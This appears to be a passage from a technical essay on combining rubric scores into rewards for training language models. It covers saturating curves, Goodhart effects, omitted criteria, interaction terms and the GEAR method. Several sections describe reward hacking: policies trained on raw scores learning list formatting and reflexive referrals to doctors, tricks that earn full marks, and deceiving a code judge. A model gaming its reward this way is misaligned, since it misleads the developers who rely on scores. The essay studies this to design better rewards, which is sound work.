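Changing the units of a score can change the result too. In the effort example, suppose the judge doubles its clarity scale. The sum of logarithms still splits the effort equally, because doubling a score only adds a constant to its logarithm. But the best value of e moves from 2/3 to 1/2 under the square-root total, and from 1/3 to 1/2 under the minimum. Shifting a scale can change which response a sum of logarithms or a geometric mean favors. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of (5, 1) have a higher geometric mean than (2, 2). If the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1,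 the same responses score (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), and the second has the higher geometric mean. A soft minimum ranks responses the same way if every score shifts by the same amount, but stretching the scale acts like raising k.

Some methods build the conversion into the reward. Murillo-González and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, so the same behaviour can earn a different reward later. Gao and colleagues pass each property through a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at the target, with a steepness inversely proportional to the improvement they require. If the steepness is 5 divided by that improvement, a molecule that has not improved gets 0.007 and one that overshoots the target by the same margin gets 0.993. For properties that should not change, Gao and colleagues multiply two sigmoids to make a plateau with steep sides. A geometric mean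 of such scores ranks molecules in the same order as a sum of log-sigmoids.

Noise in the judge's scores affects the reward in proportion to each criterion's effective weight. A saturating function therefore reduces the effect of noise on criteria with high scores and increases it on criteria with low scores. Under a logarithm, an error of 0.05 changes the reward by about 0.06 at a score of 0.9 and by about 0.5 at a score of 0.1.

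Errors in the scores also bias the minimum downward, and the bias tends to grow with the number of criteria because each one adds another chance of a score that is too low. Suppose a response deserves 0.6 on all ten criteria and the judge makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten scores averages about 0.45. A response that deserves 0.5 on one criterion and 1.0 on the other nine has an average minimum of about 0.50, so it gets a higher reward on average even though its true minimum is lower. The even response's minimum is also nearly twice as noisy as the mean of its ten scores, with a standard deviation of 0.06 against 0.03.

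Thresholds and conjunctive rewards can turn small judging errors into large errors in the reward. If scores below 0.15 trigger a veto, a judge whose error has a standard deviation of 0.05 will veto 42% of responses that deserve 0.16. If a judge correctly recognises each passed criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, a response that meets all ten criteria gets the conjunctive reward only 60% of the time.

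## Arguments for and against diminishing returns

The mathematics of a total determines which responses it favours, but a developer choosing between totals also needs a view about what makes a response good, or about how far to trust the scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a definition of "good" and derive the log-sigmoid curve from it.

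### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Their scores come from reward models trained on comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns a score r that fits

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Only differences between scores carry meaning in it, because adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. Wang and colleagues get round this by choosing a reference response for each prompt. A response counts as good if a person would prefer it to the reference, so

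p(good) = σ(r − r_ref)

The next step uses the penalty for drifting from the starting model, here β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. As before, the best policy for a utility u gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(u/β)

Wang and colleagues want a policy that behaves like the starting model on the condition that its response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to

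starting probability × p(good)

At β = 1 the two expressions match if exp(u) equals p(good), which means that

u = ln p(good) = ln σ(r − r_ref)

With another value of β, the same utility raises p(good) to the power 1/β, so a weaker penalty favours good responses more strongly.

For several criteria, they want responses that are good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

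u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + ln σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, with β = 1, two responses have a 0.99 and a 0.999 chance of beating the reference. Training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the better response, relative to the other, by about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, few readers would notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

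The other example has two criteria. One response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each, while the other has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add to the same total because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 0.818 × 99). After the transformation, the even response gains a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, over the uneven one.

These contrasts depend partly on the scale of the raw scores. A Bradley-Terry score is a log-odds, which grows without limit as a probability approaches 1. If the scores were probabilities instead, a plain sum would be 1.80 for the even response and 1.44 for the lopsided one, so it would favour balance here without any curve. Part of the argument for the log-sigmoid therefore rests on the problem with adding log-odds, and it applies less to rubric scores that already run from 0 to 1. When a score is the probability of meeting a criterion,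 the same derivation gives the plain logarithm.

### Independence and the reference

Independence here means that, for a fixed response, whether an annotator finds it helpful doesn't help predict whether the same annotator finds it harmless. The assumption doesn't require helpful responses to be harmless in general. Wang and colleagues need it because separate reward models contain no information about how the two judgements are related.

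In the two-criterion example, dependence between the judgements would matter little. Whatever the dependence, the even response has a probability between 0.80 and 0.90 of being good on both criteria, and the lopsided one has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the ratio stays between about 1.8 and 2.0. Dependence can matter more in long rubrics. A response with a 0.9 chance of being good on each of ten criteria is good on all ten 35% of the time if the judgements are independent, but this could be anywhere from 0 to 90% if they are not.

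The utility is nearly linear in the score below the reference and flattens quickly above it. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend a level that the model can reach and at which the reward model is still reliable. Their default is the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, they instead used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough.

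They also use the reference in place of weights. Lowering it for one criterion makes that criterion's reward flatten sooner, which moves effort to the others.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

The experiment trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on dialogues Anthropic had collected, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each set was used to train two reward models of 220 million parameters. The other half was for reinforcement learning, but runs that combined both criteria took prompts only from the helpfulness data.

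The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both criteria. They repeated the comparison for a range of penalty strengths. They also ran it without any training, by sampling up to 191 responses and keeping the one with the highest total.

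The transformed sum had the higher success rate in both settings. It led even when the policy had barely moved and when there was no training at all. There was little opportunity for reward hacking in those cases, which suggests that part of the gain comes from requiring success on both criteria. As the policy drifted further, the baseline's success rate fell and the gap widened. At a KL divergence of about 14, Wang and colleagues found that a response's two scores tended to be close together with the transformed sum, while the weighted sum often produced one score far above the other.

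An ablation on helpfulness tested the curve and the reference separately. Subtracting the reference without bending the scores changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because it only shifts all scores for a prompt by the same constant. Bending the scores around a fixed value of zero gave worse results than using the raw scores, so a curve that bends in the wrong place can be worse than no curve.

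This is good evidence that the method did what it was designed to do, but the success measure closely matches the goal from which the authors derived the utility. The judge was larger than the training reward models but had learned from the same preference data, so it could make the same mistakes. The experiment had only two criteria and did not compare the log-sigmoid with any other saturating function, so a cap at the reference might have worked as well.

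β was also far below 1, ranging from about 0.014 to 0.11 in the combined runs with the transformed sum. These values raise the probability of being good to a power between roughly 9 and 70. At β = 0.1, the factor of 1.8 in the second example becomes about 400. The factors in the first example become 1.09 with the transformation and about 11 billion without it.

### Errors at the top of the scale

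Another argument for flattening the reward is that high scores can be misleading. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A judge's score is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Training reinforces responses with high scores, which include overrated responses as well as excellent ones.

The case for diminishing returns depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. Strong optimisation is safe if the error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, and unwise if it is heavy-tailed. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean is real, however high the score, so flattening the reward discards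 information about the true value. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error, so there is little reason to reward it.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the harmful case. When trained on raw scores, the policy learned to format answers as lists, which the helpfulness model rewarded, and to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, which the harmlessness model rewarded. Both habits were less common after training on the transformed scores. A comparison of the training reward models with the larger judge showed that the transformation reduced overrating most among the highest-scoring responses.

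Keeping scores between 0 and 1 limits the size of any error, but a trick that always earns full marks causes much the same trouble. If the trick is as common among sampled responses as truly perfect work, half of the responses scored 1.0 don't deserve it. A smooth saturating function still ranks those responses above an honest one that scores 0.9, while a cap at 0.9 makes them tie. Neither discourages the trick enough, so a better judge or a veto like the one in Rubicon is needed.

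The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a more general argument in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). If a proxy's errors are equally likely to go either way, they cancel, and an agent does best to maximise the proxy as if it were exact. But anyone who expects maximising the proxy to leave them worse off than some default policy already believes the errors lean one way, and can build this belief into the goal. A saturating function is a crude way to do so. One reader objected that a single fact of this kind rules out very little, so the agent may find a different policy that scores high on the proxy and is just as bad.

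### Qualities missing from the reward

A rubric can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Diminishing returns might help here, since a policy with little left to gain on the measured criteria has less reason to sacrifice anything else for them. However, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result that limits how much help to expect.

In the model, a person values several qualities of the world, but a machine's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so at the boundary of what is feasible, more of one quality means less of another. The first theorem applies to any continuous reward that rises strictly with each measured quality. It shows that if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted quality is at its minimum there. If an omitted quality were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed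 resources on a measured quality. This would raise the reward, so optimisation would not have settled.

This proof does not depend on curvature, and the square root, the logarithm and the log-sigmoid all satisfy its condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Setting all four to 5 gives the best total, 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no quality can fall below zero, the system ends with 7.07 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. The result is the same whether the developer adds the two scores, adds their square roots or logarithms, or takes the lower of the two.

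The theorem does not apply to a hard cap, because a capped reward stops rising. With both measured scores capped at 5, the machine gains no reward from raising them further, and it uses only half of the budget to reach the cap. It then has no incentive to reduce diversity or well-being, but also none to protect them.

Smooth curves can help when training stops short of the limit. Suppose each unit of score adds 0.5 to the drift penalty. With a linear reward of slope 1, the gain from raising the score outweighs the added penalty all the way to a score of 1. With the curve 1 − exp(−3r), where r is the score, the slope falls below 0.5 at a score of about 0.60, so the policy stops there. How much this protects the qualities the reward omits depends on how much of the damage to them occurs at higher scores.

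Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. People care about five that the agent knows of and 100 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Every variable has diminishing returns, so spending 200 on one raises it to only about 14. An agent that maximises the mean of the five known variables still spends 200 on each of them and nothing on the rest.

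Diminishing returns begin to matter once the goal includes the unknown variables, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of counting. If a variable's level is the square root of the spending on it, the agent raises each known variable to about 8.2 and each unknown one to about 0.8. With constant returns, it would still spend everything on the five known variables.

Some of Armstrong's variables are "stiff", meaning they are 40 times as hard to raise, so an agent that maximises the expected mean leaves them near zero. He therefore replaces the mean with the minimum of the variables that people care about. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one of them matters is about 99%, so the agent treats nearly everything as essential. The variables end up at lower but far more even levels. The method requires a list of everything that people might value, and Armstrong acknowledges that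 nobody has one.

### Diminishing returns in the true value

A separate argument concerns diminishing returns in what people value, not in the reward. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong considers a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to its designers wanting time spent on the left and 49.9% to their wanting time spent on the right. With linear rewards, staying on the left forever is optimal. If the nth turn on a square is worth 1/(ln n + 1), the robot keeps returning to both. Armstrong concludes that people fear Goodhart's law partly because their values have diminishing returns while the goals they write down are linear.

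The robot's returns diminish with the total time it has spent on a square. A curve applied to each response's score doesn't take earlier responses into account, so the example better fits a curve applied to the policy's averages. Diminishing returns are also only one of Armstrong's four conditions for not worrying unduly about Goodhart effects. The goal must also weigh every candidate by its probability, put the candidates on comparable scales, and include the true goal without making it too improbable. A reader added that the rate of diminishing returns is hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would cause a milder version of the original problem.

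Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also need an assumption about the true value to show that omissions do harm. One sufficient condition is that each quality contributes separately to value and to resource use, that the resources needed to raise it never become negligible, and that the value gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as the quality rises. Under this condition, every incomplete reward eventually does as much damage as the lower limits on the omitted qualities allow.

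Leaving a quality out of the reward can do harm even without diminishing returns, as a comment under *All I know is Goodhart* illustrates. In its example, the true value is x + 2y, x and y share a budget of 20, and the reward covers only x. If x starts at 2 and y at 10, the value first rises from 22 to 30 as the machine puts unused resources into x, then falls to 20 as it takes resources away from y. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical reply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, uses the same value with a reward that covers only y. This does no harm, because y is the better use of resources anyway. With linear values, then, rewarding a single quality can be enough if it is the right one.

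Neth also argues that the general condition behind the harm result is both too weak and too strong. It doesn't guarantee that things get worse, because an omitted quality may have little room to fall. It also excludes any value with a lower limit, even though optimising an incomplete reward can fail for such values too. In his example, the true value is a sigmoid of x + y, which flattens at both ends, and maximising x alone still misses the best point. He proposes a simpler condition: some omitted quality is above its minimum today, and every world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. For a language model, this would be a quality that the starting model already has and the rubric omits, such as a natural tone.

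A reward whose weights change works better in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quality's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource. Under their assumptions, the process converges to the best outcome if a person repeatedly updates the reward to cover the most and the least sensitive qualities while the machine holds the others constant. A saturating function does something similar automatically, but only for the criteria in the rubric. Neth objects that someone who could measure every quality and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy.

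### When a weighted sum is right

Decision theory has an exact condition for adding criteria up. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering lectures, gives the test. Consider two lotteries over accuracy and clarity:

- half the time both scores are 0.9, and half the time both are 0.1;
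- half the time accuracy is 0.9 and clarity 0.1, and half the time the reverse.

Each score has the same odds in both lotteries, and only the pairing differs. Accuracy and clarity are additively independent if the developer is indifferent between the two lotteries, and would still be with any other levels in place of 0.9 and 0.1. Under Keeney and Raiffa's theorem, this holds exactly when the developer's utility is a weighted sum of one function for each criterion. The condition matters in practice because a policy that samples its responses is a lottery.

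The theorem does not specify the shape of each function, so it allows a sum of square roots as well as a sum of plain scores. A linear sum also requires the developer to be indifferent, on each criterion, between a guaranteed score of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1. Diminishing returns on single criteria and interactions between criteria are therefore separate departures from the usual linear sum, and a developer can have a reason for one without the other.

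Many pairs of criteria probably fail the lottery test. Someone who needs dosage instructions would rather take an even chance between a clear, correct answer and a useless one than be certain of getting an answer that is either correct but garbled or clear but wrong. For that reader, accuracy and clarity are complements, in Panchal's terms. Two criteria that reward different ways of explaining the same idea may be substitutes, because one good explanation is often enough.

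When the test fails, no choice of weights works everywhere. Suppose a response's value is its accuracy times its clarity. If accuracy is 1.0 and clarity is 0.2, a small gain in clarity is worth five times as much as the same gain in accuracy. If the scores are swapped, it is worth a fifth as much. Fixed weights can match at most one of these ratios. A sum of the scores' logarithms matches both, because it ranks responses in the same order as the product.

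However, the sum of logarithms does not rank lotteries in the same order as the product. If the scores in the two lotteries are independent probabilities of being good, the first lottery produces a response that is good on both criteria 41% of the time and the second only 9% of the time, yet the average sum of logarithms is −2.41 in both. The total that Wang and colleagues derived from "good on every criterion" is thus additively independent in these probabilities. This is consistent with their derivation, which aims to make the policy resemble the starting model's good responses and needs the drift penalty to do so. A developer who wants to maximise the share of responses that are good on every criterion should reward the product itself, although the product gives a weak training signal when most scores are near zero.

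Checking every pair of criteria in a long rubric would be laborious, since 20 criteria form 190 pairs. Keeney's paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives sufficient conditions for a utility function to be either additive or multiplicative, and they require only as many assumptions as there are criteria. Each assumption involves either a trade-off between two criteria or a lottery over one, so a decision-maker can reasonably judge it. Keeney applied the method to a planning problem with six criteria in Mexico City.

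### Paying more for gains near the ceiling

Some developers want the opposite curvature. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train a critic, a model that writes feedback on another model's attempt at a task. The policy tries again with the feedback, and the critic's reward depends on how far the score rises from its starting level s₀ to the revised level s₁. Each small gain at score s counts with a weight of 1/(1 − s + η), where η is 0.1. Adding up these gains gives

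critic's reward = ln((1 − s₀ + η)/(1 − s₁ + η))

Li and colleagues' reward gives 0.05 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.29 for a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. They call treating the two rises as equal the "equidistant fallacy", and argue that it discourages the critic from looking for subtle flaws in nearly perfect work. They describe their reward as "saturation-aware", a term that Huang and colleagues use in Rubicon for a reward that flattens.

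Replacing this reward with the plain difference in score lowered the results on both tasks with graded scores: WebShop, a simulated online shop, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Qwen3-4B lost more on SciWorld, where its score fell from 82.9 to 78.6, than on WebShop, where it fell from 90.0 to 86.7. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.2 points on WebShop and 2.0 on SciWorld. Li and colleagues write that the loss was larger on WebShop, where the policy is more often near the maximum score, and take this to support their explanation, but only the results for Qwen2.5-7B fit that claim.

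Their training method also weakens the stated rationale. The critic writes eight critiques of the same attempt, and the trainer normalises their rewards within that group. All eight share one starting score. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, much of the extra reward for groups that start near the ceiling therefore cancels out, as it does with saturating totals. The curve still changes how critiques within a group compare. Suppose an attempt scores 0.8 and three critiques lead to scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Plain differences give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the curved reward gives −1.11, −0.21 and 1.32. With the curved reward, the critique that repairs half of the remaining fault becomes slightly less likely, and only the one that repairs all of it becomes more likely.

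This experiment has little bearing on balance between criteria, because it uses a single score and the policy trains on the plain score. When a total combines several criteria, the difficulty of a gain is also a weak reason to reward it more. If the last few points of clarity are hard to gain and readers hardly notice them, a higher reward for those points will draw effort away from criteria that readers do notice.

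A better argument against diminishing returns is that gains near the top can be worth more. An agent that must complete 100 steps without an error succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. Raising the reliability of each step by the same amount from 50%, to 50.9%, would leave the success rate near zero. The tenfold weight that the raw Bradley-Terry score gives to moving from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore seems much more sensible here than it did for a chatbot's reply.

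The judge's scale can be another reason to make the reward steeper at high scores. If a judge scores all competent essays between 0.85 and 0.95, although experts see large differences among them, a small gain in score reflects a large gain in quality. Stretching the top of the scale, as Rubicon's targeted shaping does, then corrects the measurement. The reward can still have diminishing returns in quality, even if it rises more steeply at higher scores.

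### Choosing the curvature

The suitable curve depends on both the worth of the criterion and the behaviour of its judge.

| Situation | Suitable reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A point is worth the same at any level, whatever the other scores | Linear | The share of separate receipts that a model transcribes correctly |
| Readers gain little beyond some level | Flattening around that level | Politeness |
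| The response is useful only if it is good on every criterion | Sum of log-probabilities, or a soft minimum | Correct and readable dosage instructions |
| The judge's highest scores are easy to fake | A cap below the level where faking pays, with a veto for known tricks | A thoroughness score that rises with length |
| One failure ruins the whole result | Steepening | The reliability of each step in a long task |
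| The judge compresses differences among good responses | Stretching that undoes the compression | Essays that all score about 0.9 |

For some criteria, there are reasons to use either a steep or a flat curve at high scores. The last security flaw in a program may matter as much as all the others together, but a judge that reads the code may also be easiest to fool when only one flaw remains. A steep curve then gives the largest reward increase for deceiving the judge, while a flat one gives the policy little reason to remove the flaw. Running an attack against the program would make high scores more trustworthy, so the developer could use the steeper curve with less risk.

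## How pairwise interactions can be defined and written into a reward

Choosing a curve for each criterion assumes that a developer can value the criteria one at a time. That assumption is wrong for pairs such as the accuracy and clarity of dosage instructions. Huang and colleagues listed pairwise interaction modelling among Rubicon's methods but gave no formula for it.

The word "interaction" can refer to a fact about value, learning or measurement:

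- Two criteria interact in value if the worth of a gain on one depends on the level of the other.
- They interact in learning if training that improves one also raises or lowers the other.
- They interact in measurement if a judge's scores on them rise and fall together, because the criteria overlap or because one impression affects both verdicts.

One kind of interaction can occur without the others. For example, a judge may give almost every response the same score for grammar as for tone, even though readers value each regardless of the other. Interaction in learning depends on the policy and its training data, so measuring it requires training runs. The other two kinds bear directly on how to write the reward.

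### Cross-derivatives

Value interaction is the change in a criterion's effective weight when another score rises. For a total R, this is the cross-derivative

∂²R/∂rᵢ∂rⱼ

A positive cross-derivative makes two criteria complements, and a negative one makes them substitutes. In a separable total, the effective weight of criterion i is wᵢf′(rᵢ), which doesn't depend on rⱼ, so the cross-derivative is zero whatever the curve f. Applying diminishing returns to each criterion separately therefore models no interaction. For example, a sum of square roots adds the same reward for a given gain in clarity whether the answer is right or wrong.

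For the geometric mean G of n scores, the cross-derivative is G/(n²·rᵢ·rⱼ), which is positive for every pair. With two criteria, raising clarity from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.095 to G when accuracy is 0.9 and 0.032 when accuracy is 0.1. The soft minimum also makes every pair complementary, as does any power mean with p below 1. None of these totals can make accuracy and clarity complements while making two styles of explanation substitutes.

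The cross-derivative depends on the spacing of rewards as well as their order. For example, the logarithm of the geometric mean ranks responses exactly as the geometric mean does, but it is separable, so it has no interaction. Ranking finished responses alone can't distinguish the two totals. The lottery test for additive independence can, because it compares averages, as does a training method that maximises average reward.

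Pass/fail scores have no slopes, and the slope of a hard minimum jumps where two scores are equal. For these cases a difference replaces the derivative:

R(both met) − R(only i met) − R(only j met) + R(neither met)

The interaction between two criteria is 0 when the reward is a weighted sum. It is +1 if the reward is 1 only when both criteria pass, and −1 if the reward is 1 when at least one passes.

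### Product terms and the multilinear utility

The simplest way to give each pair its own interaction is to add products to the weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ·rᵢ·rⱼ

The second sum runs over pairs, and the cross-derivative of each pair is its coefficient wᵢⱼ. The effective weight of criterion i is wᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ·rⱼ, which can be negative. If a criterion has a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of −0.15 with each of three others, meeting it lowers the reward by 0.15 when the response already meets those three. If scores range from 0 to 1, the developer can prevent this by keeping wᵢ at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the criterion's negative coefficients.

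Keeney and Raiffa's multilinear utility also includes products of three or more criteria. For three criteria it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

where each u is a curve for one criterion. This form applies if a person's attitude to gambles on any one criterion doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. In the multiplicative utility, which is a special case, every pair coefficient equals K·kᵢ·kⱼ. The single number K then makes all pairs complements or all pairs substitutes, so a developer who needs a mixture has to use the longer form.

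### The Choquet integral

Decision analysts usually model interactions with the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every subset of criteria. Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together, and a response scores 1.0 on accuracy and 0.2 on clarity. Both criteria reach 0.2, so the first 0.2 is multiplied by 1. Only accuracy goes higher, so its remaining 0.8 is multiplied by 0.3. The total is 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44.

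With n criteria there are 2ⁿ − 2 free weights. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) describes setting them all as almost impossible even for a rather small set of criteria. Analysts therefore tend to use the two-additive version, which keeps an importance Iᵢ for each criterion and an interaction index Iᵢⱼ for each pair:

C = Σ Iᵢ·rᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ·|rᵢ − rⱼ|

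The importances add up to 1. As *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) explains, the index runs from −1 for maximal redundancy to +1 for maximal complementarity. A positive index subtracts from the reward in proportion to the gap between two scores, and a negative index adds to it. With importances of 0.5 each, the totals are:

| Interaction index | Weight of either criterion alone | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
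|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

This total would be the minimum of the two scores at an interaction of +1, and the maximum at −1. Modelling interactions can therefore help or hurt balance, depending on their sign.

The even response scores 0.60 in every row because it has no gap. With weights of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.4 on the product term, the product form also gives the lopsided response 0.44, but it gives the even one only 0.50 because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36.

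For pass/fail scores, the two forms give the same result, because the product of two verdicts equals the lower one. At an index of +0.4, the first pass adds 0.3 and the second adds 0.7. At −0.4, these amounts are swapped, so a negative index gives diminishing returns across two pass/fail criteria. A curve applied to each verdict separately cannot do this. Taking the square root of the share of criteria met in a group of two is equivalent to an index of −0.41, since the first pass adds 0.71 and the second adds 0.29.

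The Choquet integral compares scores across criteria, so 0.6 for accuracy has to mean as much as 0.6 for clarity. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) avoids the need for a common scale by adding terms for pairs of criteria to a sum of curves, one for each criterion.

The two-additive version is also too weak for some purposes. The absolute values of a criterion's interaction indices can add up to at most twice its importance, because otherwise the total could fall when a score rises. Failing one criterion while fully meeting the rest therefore lowers the total by at most twice that criterion's importance. In a rubric of ten equally important criteria, such a response would still score at least 0.8. A developer who wants one failure to cancel the reward needs a veto or a conjunctive rule.

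### Counting and fitting the terms

A rubric with n criteria has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 criteria and 435 for 30. A full Choquet integral would need 1,022 numbers for 10 criteria and more than a billion for 30.

An expert can supply an index directly. If a response that meets either criterion alone is worth 0.3 and one that meets both is worth 1, the index is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) recommends the two-additive version partly because people only have to think about two criteria at a time. But 435 such questions are still a lot, and many developers use a new rubric for every prompt, so an answer about a pair in one rubric may not apply to the next.

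Fitting the terms to data takes less expert time. The two-additive total is a weighted sum of the individual scores and the lower score of each pair, so an analyst can compute these scores for every response and run a logistic regression on which of two responses people preferred. The regression needs constraints that keep the total from falling as a score rises, and it needs responses that meet one criterion and fail the other. If responses nearly always pass both criteria or fail both, the lower score is almost identical to each separate score, and the analyst can't tell from the data whether passing both is worth more than the sum of passing each alone.

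It is uncertain how much interaction terms would improve a reward. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, linear models, sums of curves, and sums of curves with interaction terms can all do as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor, on some preferences where a better criterion never lowers the overall score. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, a flexible method that assumes only this condition beat linear regression on every dataset. It removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could remove, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from interactions between criteria and how much came from fitting curves to single criteria.

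Missing criteria may matter more than missing interactions. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, predicted real editorial decisions, awards and votes. One set of models received only scores on a large set of discovered criteria and programmatic checks, combined by a language model that could in principle represent any interaction between them. Another set also received the text. In humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria captured 61 to 85% of the measured preference. If the scores don't contain the information needed to predict the rest, adding interaction terms can't recover it.

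No published reward for training language models appears to fit a separate interaction term to each pair of criteria. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) comes close. It fits two models to predict human preference from ten judges' scores. One is a sum of curves, which has no pair terms, and the other is a small neural network, which can represent interactions but doesn't estimate a separate term for each pair. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) trains two-additive Choquet layers, which include pair terms, but it uses them to classify images.

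### Prerequisites in GEAR

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the interactions on what the criteria mean instead of fitting them. A weighted sum can credit a response for its use of evidence when its facts are wrong, or penalise it for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. The paper's method, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), treats each criterion as an event that may or may not hold. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B uses the prompt and rubric to build a graph of the criteria, with three types of link from "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them.

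| Type of link | Meaning | Share of the child's score kept if the parent fails (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | The child makes more sense if the parent holds | 0.6 |
| Strong prerequisite | The child is worth little without the parent | 0.2 |
| Activation | The parent determines whether the child applies | 0 |

The judge scores every criterion separately from 0 to 1, and GEAR reads each score p as the probability that the criterion holds. Working from parents to children, it computes an adjusted probability

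qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)·λⱼᵢ)

with one factor for each parent j. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence and 0.2 for factual grounding, its strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

For a child with one parent that has no parents of its own, the child's contribution expands to

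wᵢ·λ·pᵢ + wᵢ·(1 − λ)·pᵢ·pⱼ

GEAR is therefore a product-term model in which the type of link sets the coefficient, so there are far fewer coefficients to choose. The average rubric in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, has 11.5 criteria and about 60 pairs. GEAR links about 11 of those pairs and needs only three values of λ. Two annotators checked 180 links across the study's three benchmarks and accepted 91.7% of them, but they didn't look for links that the model had missed.

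The links can only reduce a child's contribution, so GEAR can't represent two desirable criteria that substitute for each other. Penalties can also give the policy a higher reward for failing a core criterion than for meeting it. Suppose the core criterion is worth 5 points and is a strong prerequisite for a penalty of 8. If a response contains the error, meeting the core criterion gives 5 − 8 = −3 points, while failing it gives −8 × 0.2 = −1.6.

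Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, changing only the aggregation, and ran each version three times. Qwen3-8B judged the training responses, and the larger Qwen3-32B judged the final ones. These are the average scores on HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal cases):

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
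| Hard gating with the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

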